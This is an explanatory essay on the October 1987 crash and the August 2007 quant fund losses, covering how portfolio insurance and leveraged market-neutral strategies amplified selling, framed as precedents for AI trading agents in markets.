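# The 1987 crash and the August 2007 quant fund losses as precedents for AI agents in markets

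## How portfolio insurance worked before October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Institutions using a strategy called portfolio insurance were among the heaviest sellers. In August 2007 several quant funds, which use computers to choose trades by statistical rules, held similar positions and lost money together within days. People concerned about AI cite both episodes as evidence that similar automated strategies can fail at the same time. They fear the same from AI trading agents, which use machine-learning models to decide on trades and can place them with little human involvement.

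Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling stocks as prices fall and buying them as prices rise, to keep a portfolio's value above a chosen floor. The strategy is cautious for a single fund but dangerous when many funds use it at once.

An investor who sells short borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. A stock index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index such as the S&P 500. Investors can sell these futures to reduce their exposure to the market without selling any shares. Index arbitrage means buying whichever is cheaper, an index future or its underlying stocks, and selling the other. The two prices must meet when the contract expires, so the arbitrageur earns the difference. These trades also carry buying or selling pressure from one market into the other.

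Market makers are traders who stand ready to buy and sell. In 1987, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had one, called the "specialist", who had a duty to keep trading orderly. In the Chicago futures markets, several competed. Market makers supply liquidity, which is the market's capacity to absorb an order without a large change in price. Price impact is the change that the order itself causes. Liquidity is relative to the size of the order, so a market that easily absorbs a $10 million sale may fall sharply on a $1 billion sale.

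### From an option formula to a product

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a set price, the exercise price, on or before a set date. Someone who owns stocks and a put on them has insurance in the ordinary sense. If the stocks end below the exercise price, the put makes up the difference. If they rise, the owner keeps the gain, less the cost of the put.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. The version of their argument that became standard owes much to Robert Merton. In that version, as MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity*, an investor can hold a mix of the underlying shares and cash, adjust it continuously, and get exactly the same returns as the option in every situation the model allows. The mix and the option should therefore have the same price.

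Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, saw in 1976 that, by this argument, a pension fund could use stocks and cash to create its own put instead of buying one. The idea came to him during a sleepless night that September, according to Peter Bernstein's book *Capital Ideas*, which the South China Morning Post cites. The puts available to buy suited such funds poorly. Abken, in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, an article that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published shortly after the crash, notes that exchange-traded index options lasted nine months at most and came with only a few exercise prices. Jacobs (1997), in *Capital Ideas and Market Realities*, adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission limited how many one investor could hold.

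Leland went into business with Mark Rubinstein, also of Berkeley, and John O'Brien. Their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, began marketing portfolio insurance in 1982, according to *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*. Stock index futures began trading the same year and made the product practical. Banks, brokers and insurance companies soon sold their own versions.

### Imitating a put with stocks and cash

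Write S for the level of the index and K for the exercise price. When the put expires, stocks plus put are worth whichever is larger, S or K. Before then, the Black-Scholes formula gives their combined value as

S × N₁ + K × DF × N₂

where DF is a discount factor that converts a future payment into today's money, and N₁ and N₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the formula supplies. The formula doubles as a recipe. The first term is the amount to hold in stocks, the second the amount to hold in Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt and as good as cash. N₁, which traders call delta, approaches 1 when the index is far above the exercise price and 0 when it is far below. A fund that follows the recipe therefore sells stocks all the way down and buys them all the way up.

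Abken simulated the strategy using real prices. One portfolio started on 3 September 1986, with the S&P 500 at 250.08, and was meant to show no loss on 1 December. On 11 September the index fell 4.8 percent. Delta went from 0.204 to 0.119, and the stock holding was cut by 45 percent, from 48.13 to 26.69. The insurance had limited the portfolio's loss to 1.0 percent, while the index was 5.9 percent below its starting value. The market then recovered. By 1 December an investor who had simply held the index was up 0.41 percent, including dividends, while the insured portfolio was down 0.60 percent because it had sold stock at low prices and bought it back at higher ones.

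The fund pays for the insurance through that shortfall instead of an upfront premium. The shortfall could be large in a good year. Over all of 1986, Abken's uninsured portfolio gained 19.65 percent, while the one with a floor at its starting value gained 9.39 percent. In 1974, a terrible year for stocks, the uninsured portfolio lost 25.9 percent and the insured one gained 2.16 percent.

Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, names two conditions that this imitation of a put depends on: trading has to be cheap, and prices have to move continuously, without jumps that leave a fund no chance to trade on the way. The fund also lacks what the buyer of a real put has, a counterparty who has agreed in advance to take the loss. It can only expect that buyers will turn up when it needs to sell. Jacobs points out that customers signed up for the insurance in large numbers,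 while nobody tried to recruit investors for the other side.

In practice, most insured funds kept their shares and sold S&P 500 futures against them. Someone who owns the index and has sold a future on it gains on one whatever they lose on the other, and so earns roughly the Treasury bill rate. Selling futures therefore has the same effect as selling stocks and putting the money in bills. It was also quicker and cheaper. In his simulations, Abken assumed a trading cost of 0.33 percent for futures and 1 percent for stocks and bills. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed after the crash with Nicholas Brady as chairman, also found that several major vendors had to use futures because they had no authority to trade anything else and no access to their clients' shares.

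Running portfolio insurance still took human judgment, and Abken thought the practice "as much an art as a science". Each round of trading cost money, so vendors ran their models at intervals and traded in batches, as Carlson (2007) describes in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. They also had to estimate how much prices would fluctuate, which the formula requires but nobody can observe, and decide when a futures price was too poor to accept.

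### A worked example

Option replication is awkward to follow by hand. A simpler rule shows the same behaviour: the constant-proportion rule, which Khuman, Maringer and Constantinou trace to work by Perold in 1986 and by Black and Jones in 1987. Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, calls it an option-free variation on what insurers were doing in 1987. It is a simplification. It has no expiry date, and for each 1 percent fall it always sells the same fraction of the stocks held, whereas an option-based program sells faster or slower depending on the time left and the distance from the exercise price. With a multiplier of 3, the rule is

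stock exposure = 3 × (assets − floor)

Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and a floor of 80, which leaves a gap of 20. The fund holds three times that gap, or 60, in stocks and the other 40 in cash. Stocks then fall 10 percent twice in a row, and the fund trades after each fall.

| | Stocks before trading | Cash before trading | Assets | Target for stocks | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
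| After the first 10% fall | 54 | 40 | 94 | 42 | 12 |
| After the second 10% fall | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

The fund loses 6 in the first fall, which shrinks the gap above the floor from 20 to 14 and its target for stocks from 60 to 42. It has 54 in stocks, so it must sell 12. If stocks had dropped by more than a third before the fund could trade, it would have lost more than 20 and fallen below the floor.

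The sale of 12 is a fifth of the fund's initial stock holdings, or 2 percent for every 1 percent that prices fell. This is close to real practice. According to the Task Force, the typical insurance model called for sales of more than 20 percent after a 10 percent decline.

### When the selling moves the price

In the example, the price falls for outside reasons and the fund's own sale doesn't change it. That is roughly true for one small fund, but not for a large group of funds selling on the same signal.

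Suppose that each 1 percent fall causes sales that lower the price by a further k percent, with k below 1. An initial fall of D then brings on a second fall of kD, the second brings on a third of k²D, and so on. The total is

D + kD + k²D + … = D / (1 − k)

An initial fall of 5 percent becomes 10 percent if k is 0.5 and 25 percent if k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, because each round of selling produces another just as large. Prices then keep falling until something outside the rule stops them, such as bargain hunters buying or insurers abandoning their instructions.

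k is the dollar amount of stock that the funds sell for each 1 percent fall, multiplied by the price impact of each dollar sold. The amount sold is proportional to the insured money. If funds sell 2 percent of their stocks for each 1 percent fall, they sell $1.2 billion when $60 billion of stocks is insured and $1.8 billion when $90 billion is insured. The additional fall caused by this selling grows faster than the insured money. If k is 0.125, an initial fall of 5 percent becomes 5.7 percent. If the insured money quadruples and nothing else changes, k rises to 0.5 and the same initial fall becomes 10 percent.

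These values of k are illustrative, and the formula, which holds k constant, is not a forecast. In the table, the second sale is smaller than the first because the fund has less left to sell, which lowers k. But k can also rise during a sell-off, because each dollar of sales can move prices more as market makers run short of capital.

The loop depended on index arbitrage, which linked the futures insurers sold in Chicago to the shares traded in New York. Abken describes the sequence that critics feared. Insurers' sales push the futures price below the index. Arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell the stocks. Stock prices fall, and insurers, following their models, sell more futures. In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017), who says he was at the center of the crash, calls portfolio insurance a "programmatic positive-feedback strategy".

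How far prices move also depends on what other traders believe about the selling. A trader who sees a huge sell order may suspect that the seller knows something bad and bid lower, but might see a bargain if told that the seller is only following a formula. Jacobs reports a 1990 model by Gerard Gennotte and Leland in which 5 percent of the market is insured. Prices in the model fall 30 percent if other investors know nothing of the insurers' plans, and 1 percent if they know them fully.

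Replicating puts through trading made it hard for others to see how much investors planned to sell if prices fell. A put that trades on an exchange has a public price, which rises as more people want protection. Before the crash, Grossman (1987) argued in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* that when trading strategies replace real puts, less of this information reaches the people who could set capital aside to supply liquidity.

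### How much money followed the rule by autumn 1987

The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets at the time of the crash, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. Abken puts the range at $60 billion to $100 billion. By either estimate, it was a small part of the market. Households owned about $3.2 trillion of stock, directly or through mutual and pension funds. The Task Force's range is about 2 to 3 percent of that, well below the 5 percent in Gennotte and Leland's model.

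The Task Force estimated that a 10 percent fall in the market implied at least $12 billion of selling by portfolio insurers. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists had combined buying power of perhaps $3 billion. Others could buy too, and much of the selling would go to the Chicago futures market first, but the specialists were the ones with a duty to buy.

The Task Force found that pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into stocks as the market rose, because they thought the insurance would let them get out quickly if prices fell.

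In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, Shiller (1988) doubts that the mathematics of portfolio insurance changed investors' behaviour very much, since they had been selling into declines to limit their losses long before anyone derived a formula for it. In his survey just after the crash, 5.5 percent of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent had some policy of selling once losses reached a set point, as did 10.1 percent of wealthy individuals. If Shiller is right, the total value of insured portfolios understates the assets held by investors who would sell in a fall. It may also overstate how much selling the new product added, because some of its customers would have sold anyway.

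On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" in a declining market (quoted in Carlson). Readers of that article knew that the selling might come, but not how much there would be or at what prices. In Gennotte and Leland's model, the fall stays small if investors know both.

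## October 1987: how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains

Two days after the *Wall Street Journal* article appeared, stocks began to fall in response to news unrelated to portfolio insurance.

### The first three days and the weekend backlog

At 8:30 on the morning of Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. Traders sold dollars and Treasury bonds. The yield on the thirty-year bond passed 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made stocks less attractive. The same morning, members of the House Ways and Means Committee announced a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers, and speculators sold the shares of likely takeover targets. The Brady Report, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, treats these two announcements as the triggers.

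The Dow fell 95 points on Wednesday, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday, about 10 percent in all. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of stock on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. Under their models, a fall that large required at least $12 billion of sales, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly all week, yet over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday.

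Hedge funds, investment banks, and a few pension funds and money managers anticipated the portfolio insurers' sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. By the Task Force's count, these traders sold $1.4 billion of stock on Friday and bought $1.1 billion. A few mutual funds also had selling left to do, because on Friday alone their customers withdrew $750 million more than the funds raised by selling stock.

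### Monday and Tuesday

Before the New York Stock Exchange opened on Monday 19 October, sell orders worth almost $500 million were waiting in DOT, its electronic order system. Many specialists delayed opening their stocks. Carlson cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that at 10:00, 95 of the S&P 500 stocks, with 30 percent of the index's value, had still not opened. The published index still used Friday's closing prices for those stocks, so it was too high. Futures had opened on time and fallen, and they looked very cheap compared with the index.

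Index arbitrageurs therefore placed orders to sell stock at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the stocks finally opened, prices were far lower, and the arbitrageurs received less than they had expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures, which set off a brief rally in both markets.

Portfolio insurers' sales overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 2:00 they sold about $1.3 billion of futures and about $900 million of stock. One institution sold baskets of stock in thirteen batches of just under $100 million each. Over the day, index arbitrageurs transferred another $1.7 billion of selling from Chicago to New York by buying futures and selling shares.

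After 2:00 this link broke down. DOT was so far behind that arbitrageurs could not tell what price their stock would fetch, and some stopped buying futures. Futures fell to 20 points below the stock index. That gap made stocks look expensive and further falls look likely, so stock buyers also held back. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738. S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29 percent.

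By Tuesday the danger had spread to credit. Clearinghouses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, had required their members to deposit $3 billion on Monday to cover losses, and banks were growing wary of lending to those members. Before the markets opened, the Federal Reserve affirmed its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity", meaning credit for the financial system rather than purchases of shares. It also encouraged banks to keep lending to other firms in the markets, as Carlson describes.

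The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. Then portfolio insurers and other traders sold futures again. The New York exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account, so the usual buyers of cheap futures were missing. Between 10:00 and 12:15 the futures price fell 27 percent, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended trading, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Large companies turned the market around that afternoon by announcing they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

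The midday suspension of futures trading is the closest thing in the record to an experiment. Stocks rose while portfolio insurers were shut out of the futures market, their main place to sell, and fell when it reopened. But the suspension also removed the alarming futures price from traders' screens, so we can't tell how much of the movement in stocks came from the insurers' selling and how much from the fear that price caused.

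### The Brady Report's case

On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, out of almost $21 billion traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Insurers as a group sold $4 billion of futures, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding market makers' trades. Three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of those futures sales. One insurer sold $1.7 billion across the two markets. The Task Force estimated that the insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode, far more than they sold. The insurers sold regardless of price, and others had a reason to sell before the insurers sold more.

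The Task Force thought that insurers had adopted the strategy under an "illusion of liquidity". Much of the futures market's enormous volume on a normal day came from market makers, who bought and sold all day but ended it with small positions. A fund could easily conclude from that volume that the market would absorb its own sales. On 19 October, market makers on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange bought 48,487 contracts, almost a third of the total, but sold nearly as many. Their net purchases were 1,743 contracts, worth $221 million. New York's specialists bought a net $486 million of stock. Together, the two groups provided about $700 million of lasting demand, against insurers' sales of about $6 billion. Other investors had to buy the rest, and those who judge a stock by its value need time to decide.

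### The case that insurers sold too little

Rubinstein, who had helped to invent and sell portfolio insurance, calculated that it accounted for perhaps 12 percent of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October. He thought this was too little to matter much compared with the country's deficits, the falling dollar and doubts about the market system itself. According to the futures regulator's data on large traders, portfolio insurers accounted for 12 to 24 percent of all selling in S&P 500 futures that day.

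Leland and Rubinstein estimated in 1988 that portfolio insurers' sales amounted to 0.2 percent of all stock, and asked how the sale of one share in every 500 could lower the market by 20 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, quote that passage along with a calculation by Brennan and Schwartz, in whose model the insurers' sales had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the whole decline.

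These figures conflict less than they seem to, because each divides the insurers' sales by something different.

| What the insurers' share on 19 October is a share of | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Futures volume, leaving out market makers | over 40% | Task Force |
| All selling of S&P 500 futures | 12–24% | Futures regulator's data |
| Stock and futures trading combined | about 15% | Calculated from the Task Force's totals |
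| Change in net sold positions | about 12% | Rubinstein |
| Value of all American stocks | 0.2% | Leland and Rubinstein, in Kyle and Obizhaeva |

None of these shares settles how far the selling moved prices. That depends on how many buyers were willing to take the other side.

A stronger objection is that markets could evidently crash without portfolio insurers of their own. In 1988 Richard Roll compared 22 national stock markets, in work that Peter Fortune summarized for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993. October 1987 was the only month since the start of 1981 in which all 22 had fallen. Roll found no significant relationship between how far a country's market fell and whether it had trading in index futures or options, the instruments most American insurers used. American stocks also fell less than stocks elsewhere.

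Foreign markets could still have been following New York. The Task Force observed that American trading tended to lead other markets. London had fallen 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Part of that drop was a delayed response to Friday's fall in America, because a hurricane had closed the London market that day. Fortune also notes that Roll gave no reason why investors all over the world should have revised their expectations so sharply at once.

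Shiller's survey suggests that fear was already widespread before the crash. About a third of individual investors and half of institutions reported thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before 19 October. None of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions mentioned the takeover bill. Shiller concluded that people who already had a crash in mind took the previous week's losses as the start of one. Since he asked them after the event, some may have exaggerated how worried they had been. His explanation is also compatible with a role for portfolio insurers, whose sales contributed to the losses that frightened other investors.

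Two studies of price data cast doubt on the loop between the futures and stock markets. In such a loop, price changes in each market would lead to later changes in the other. Gary Santoni's analysis of minute-by-minute prices for 19 October, as reported in Fortune, found that futures prices led stock prices but not the reverse. However, stock trades were reported late that day, so the recorded order may be wrong. *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (Grossman 1988) found no relation over ten months between the daily intensity of program trading (computer-assisted trading of whole baskets of stocks) and how much prices moved. But daily totals cannot show what happened within an hour, and most of those days were ordinary.

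Fortune blames the stock exchange more than the futures market. Printers on the trading floor ran as much as 75 minutes behind. Specialists matched sell orders with buy orders that customers had placed before they knew how bad things were, and the published index stayed too high even after most stocks had opened. Prices of index options implied a market level close to the futures price. This evidence suggests that slow reporting in New York caused part of the gap between the index and futures prices that frightened investors, and that insurers had not pushed futures as far below the true value of stocks as it appeared.

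### Why modest selling could have a large effect

Leland later helped to answer his own question about the one share in 500 with *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland 1989). The paper starts from the fact that most investors cannot observe what a stock is worth and judge it partly by its price. If portfolio insurers sell and the price drops, these investors may think others have heard bad news. They then lower their own estimate of the stock's value, when they might otherwise have bought it as a bargain.

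With enough hidden selling by portfolio insurers, a lower price can reduce the amount of stock that investors want to hold. More than one price can then balance supply and demand, and a little bad news can move the market from the higher price to a much lower one, even if nobody panics or behaves irrationally. The model shows that a small volume of insurance could cause a crash, but not that it did so in October 1987.

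Grossman had warned in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* that prices can become more volatile simply because investors do not know how much portfolio insurance is in place.

Kyle and Obizhaeva tried to measure how much the insurers' selling lowered prices. They think it is a mistake to apply the conventional rule for single stocks to the whole market. Under that rule, selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowers its price by at most 1 percent, which would make the insurers responsible for a fall of at most 0.63 percent. But large independent trading decisions occur about every four minutes in one of the smaller S&P 500 stocks and about every second in the market as a whole, some 225 times as often. Kyle and Obizhaeva therefore treat selling 5 percent of the whole market's daily volume as equivalent to selling 5 percent of a single stock's daily volume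 every day for 225 days.

They calibrated their formula on more than 400,000 orders that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 when moving portfolios between managers. They applied it to the $13.75 billion that portfolio insurers sold on 15, 16, 19 and 20 October 1987. The formula implies that these sales would lower prices by 12 to 17 percent, depending on how many months of earlier trading it uses. The Dow fell 32 percent from 14 to 20 October, so the sales would explain between a little over a third and about half of that fall.

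The estimate extrapolates far beyond its data, which cover single stocks in another period. The same method predicts a fall of 46 percent for the 1929 crash, when the market actually fell 25 percent. Other models of price impact that Kyle and Obizhaeva tried predict a fall of no more than 2 percent for 1987. Kyle had also worked on the staff of the Task Force that wrote the Brady Report, and Rubinstein had sold portfolio insurance, so neither man's estimate comes from an outsider.

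News explains the start of the decline much better than its worst day. A standard formula sets the ratio of stock prices to earnings at 1 / (r − g), where r is the return that investors require and g is the expected growth of earnings. Fortune applies it to Treasury yields, which rose 0.32 percentage points from Tuesday to Friday. At a ratio of 20, an equal rise in r would lower prices by about 6.4 percent, and stocks fell about 10 percent. On Monday yields rose only 0.01 points, enough to lower prices by 0.2 percent, but the S&P 500 fell 20.5 percent. Corporate insiders, who should know when their own companies are worth less, bought unusually heavily that month.

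Portfolio insurers amplified the fall but did not start it, since their rule was to sell only after prices had dropped. Their selling also does not seem to explain all of the decline that followed. The Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering only a fifth to a third of the 769 points it had lost from 13 to 19 October. If forced selling had been the whole cause, prices should have recovered much more once it stopped. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, the insurers' selling was enough to turn a serious decline into a historic one, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

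### Circuit breakers and advance notice

The Task Force recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a price move of a set size. A pause would give firms time to settle their debts and check that their trading partners were solvent. Exchanges could also use it to publicize how many sell orders lacked buyers, which could attract investors looking for bargains. The Task Force also hoped that a known limit on trading would discourage funds from adopting strategies that assumed they could always sell. Even without such rules, trading had stopped in October when order systems jammed and phone lines were busy.

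New York and Chicago adopted circuit breakers in October 1988 but did not coordinate them across markets. As Fortune describes them, a 250-point fall in the Dow closed the stock market for an hour, and a 400-point fall closed it for two. Smaller falls in S&P 500 futures set off shorter pauses in Chicago and delayed computerized orders in New York. After amendments in 1990, a halt on the New York exchange also stopped trading in index futures and options, but a halt in futures did not necessarily stop trading in stocks. The triggers were fixed in points, so a smaller percentage fall set them off as the market rose. A 250-point fall was 11.6 percent of the Dow in 1988 and about 7.5 percent by early 1993.

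A trading pause can also trigger the selling it is meant to stop. Shortly after 1:00 on 19 October, news reports quoted the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission as being open to a very temporary halt. According to Carlson, traders who feared being unable to get out reportedly sold at once. Early experience with the new rules was mixed. On 13 October 1989, pauses in futures trading did little to steady a falling market, but in July 1990 prices rebounded after a 16-minute pause. In the discussion printed with Shiller's paper, Fischer Black said he had come to think that price limits might have kept more people in the market in 1987. Shiller expected them to work once, after which trading would move elsewhere.

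The work of Grossman and of Gennotte and Leland suggests a different remedy, which is to make the planned selling public. Funds could buy exchange-traded puts, whose prices are public, and Rubinstein expected more of them to do so after the crash. Funds that kept to a trading rule could announce how much they would sell at each price level. Buyers would then have time to raise money and would know that the sales were not based on bad news. But the traders who sold ahead of the insurers in October 1987 already had a fair idea of the selling to come. A published schedule would have given them exact amounts, and it would have steadied prices only if it attracted more buyers than traders selling ahead.

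## August 2007: why similar quant funds lost money together

Most of the quant funds hit hardest in August 2007 were market-neutral funds, which buy some stocks and sell others short in similar amounts, so that moves of the whole market roughly cancel. Their investors expected to earn about as much in a bad month for stocks as in a good one. None of the quant funds that lost money that month used portfolio insurance or any other rule for selling in a falling market.

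### Heavy losses in a calm market

On Tuesday 7 August and Wednesday 8 August, many of these funds took losses far larger than any in their records, although the S&P 500 rose on both days. On Thursday the index fell 2.95 percent and the funds lost more. On Friday the index hardly moved, but the stocks the funds owned recovered and the ones they had sold short fell back, which reversed much of the losses.

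*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) lists losses reported in the press. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7 percent so far that month. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18 percent by Wednesday, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve.

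Portfolios that traded on different time scales, and were usually only weakly correlated, suddenly moved together. *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (Kane and Enos, 2008) puts the correlations between them at more than 80 percent. In *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, Pedersen (2009), who was affiliated with the large quant manager AQR, cites estimates that quant funds held $300 billion to $400 billion of long and short positions in stocks by mid-2007. Some banks that lend to hedge funds estimated that the funds cut those positions by about half. On the Tuesday, a typical quant portfolio fell in 90 percent of the day's ten-minute intervals, a steadier decline than news alone would produce.

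### Simulating a fund from public prices

Because hedge funds keep their trades secret, Khandani and Lo ran a simple strategy from the academic literature on the daily prices of several thousand American stocks. They used its profits and losses as a rough gauge of what was happening to real funds.

The strategy is contrarian: each day it buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. With N stocks, the rule is

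weight on stock i = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

Suppose there are three stocks, with an average return yesterday of 1 percent.

| Stock | Yesterday's return | Return minus average | Weight | Position, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3% | −1% | $300 short |
| B | 0% | −1% | +0.33% | $100 long |
| C | −1% | −2% | +0.67% | $200 long |

The weights add up to zero, so the fund is short as many dollars as it is long. It buys B even though B did not fall, because B lagged the average. The fund profits if A now does worse than B and C. Some of that profit is payment for supplying liquidity. If an impatient seller pushed C down yesterday, for example, the fund buys C at a discount, much as a market maker would.

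Suppose a second fund holds the same positions and has to close them. It must buy back $300 of A and sell $100 of B and $200 of C. If these orders push A up 1 percent and B and C down 1 percent, the first fund loses $3 on A, $1 on B and $2 on C without trading. The departing fund also loses money, because it buys A as it rises and sells B and C as they fall. If its average price for each stock is halfway through the move, it loses $3. Both funds can take these losses without knowing that the other exists. The market index barely moves, because the departing fund buys as many dollars of stock as it sells.

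The first fund's loss of $6 is 1 percent of its $600 in positions. The percentage of its own capital that it lost depends on its leverage, the ratio of its positions to that capital. If the fund has $300 of capital, its leverage is 2 and it has lost 2 percent of its capital; if it has $75, its leverage is 8 and it has lost 8 percent.

American rules let ordinary investors hold $2 of positions per $1 of capital, half long and half short. Khandani and Lo call this level "unleveraged" and multiply its returns by four to calculate returns at 8 to 1.

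| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy, 2 to 1 | Contrarian strategy, 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, a fund using the strategy that started Tuesday with $100 had about $75 by Thursday evening. Friday's rebound brought it back to about $93 if it kept its leverage, but only to about $84 if it had halved its leverage before Friday, as a frightened manager or lender might have insisted.

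The simulation leaves out trading costs, and a real fund could not have earned the simulated historical returns. The simulation is better evidence of when such funds were under pressure than of how much any of them lost.

### The unwind hypothesis

To unwind a portfolio is to close its positions, often under pressure from lenders or risk limits. Khandani and Lo think that one or more large unwinds started the losses, and that years of shrinking profits had left other funds unable to withstand them.

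The contrarian strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day before costs in 1995, 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007. Returns fell as more funds competed for the same trades, technology improved and stock prices fluctuated less. Investors still wanted the old returns, so managers borrowed more to get them. Khandani and Lo had no records of what funds actually borrowed, but they calculate that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8 to 1 in 2006 and almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to match the 1998 return.

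In their account, the trigger came from outside the stock market. Banks and hedge funds had lost heavily on American subprime mortgages that summer. A bank or fund with both mortgage investments and a quant stock portfolio may have needed cash to satisfy its lenders, and stocks were much easier to sell than mortgage securities. The timing fits, since firms usually finish valuing their holdings several business days after the end of a month. The S&P 500's rise on Tuesday and Wednesday also suggests that the seller was market-neutral, because a fund that mainly owned stocks would have pushed the index down by selling them.

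Other funds lost money because they held similar positions. Their managers had studied the same price histories, found the same patterns, and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. Pedersen points out that funds can arrive at similar positions without copying each other. In the standard theory of investment, everyone who analyses the same data correctly ends up with the same portfolio.

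Those losses could force further sales. Cont and Wagalath (2012), in *Fire sales forensics*, give the example of a fund with $10 million of capital and $90 million of debt, which may hold at most $12 of assets per $1 of capital. If its $100 million of assets falls 5 percent, it has $95 million of assets and $5 million of capital, a ratio of 19 to 1. To get back to 12 to 1, it must sell $35 million of assets. Although the borrowing limit isn't designed as a trading strategy, it makes the fund sell after a fall, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

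Funds also had reasons to sell before they had to. In Pedersen's simplified model, two traders each hold 8 shares priced at $116, and each share sold lowers the price by $1. If one has to sell everything and the other does nothing, the seller gets an average of $112 a share. If the other sells at the same time, the price drops to $100 and both get an average of $108. The second trader can then buy back at an average of $104, gaining $4 a share at the expense of the trader who had to sell. The price falls, rebounds and settles below where it started, as prices did in August 2007. The traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in October 1987 made the same calculation.

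Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the pressure came from selling. If investors had learned something bad about the companies that quant funds owned, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so fast.

### The comparison with 1998, and whether "quant" failed

Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly bonds, came close to collapse. The strategy gained 0.96 percent on the day of the default and 1.04 percent on the day Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million. They concluded that the crisis had not reached this kind of stock trading. The results don't fit that conclusion perfectly, since the strategy lost 1.62 percent on 31 August, more than on 7 August 2007. But it gained 6.59 percent the next day and never had three bad days in a row.

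They offer three explanations for the difference: by 2007, more firms ran both bond and stock strategies, more money was in quant stock funds, and those funds probably borrowed more. Hedge fund returns partly support the first explanation. The correlation between funds that run several strategies and funds that buy and short stocks was much higher in 2001–2007 than in 1994–2000, though calmer stock markets account for part of the increase.

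Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to address whether quantitative investing had failed. Suppose several large funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one, a rule that contains no information about any company. If one fund had to liquidate quickly, all of them would lose money, and the loss would depend on how much it liquidated and how fast. A fund's losses in such a liquidation are therefore weak evidence about whether its reasons for choosing stocks were good.

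The funds' risk models estimated future losses from past price movements, as if the danger came only from outside the funds. The models left out the effect of many funds selling the same positions at once, which would not appear in historical data until it happened. An analyst named Rothman, writing within weeks of the losses, said quants had become "our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

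A manager who did see the danger had little reason to cut leverage alone. If all the other funds cut theirs, the market became safer and the one fund that kept its leverage earned more than its rivals. Khandani and Lo compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement that would benefit them all.

### Selling that began in July

Khandani and Lo (2008) returned to the episode in a second paper with the same main title, published in 2011. This time they used records of individual trades and simulated five common ways of picking stocks. Three were based on how cheap a share was relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and two on momentum in the share price or in earnings. Each simulated portfolio bought the highest-ranked tenth of stocks and shorted the lowest-ranked tenth.

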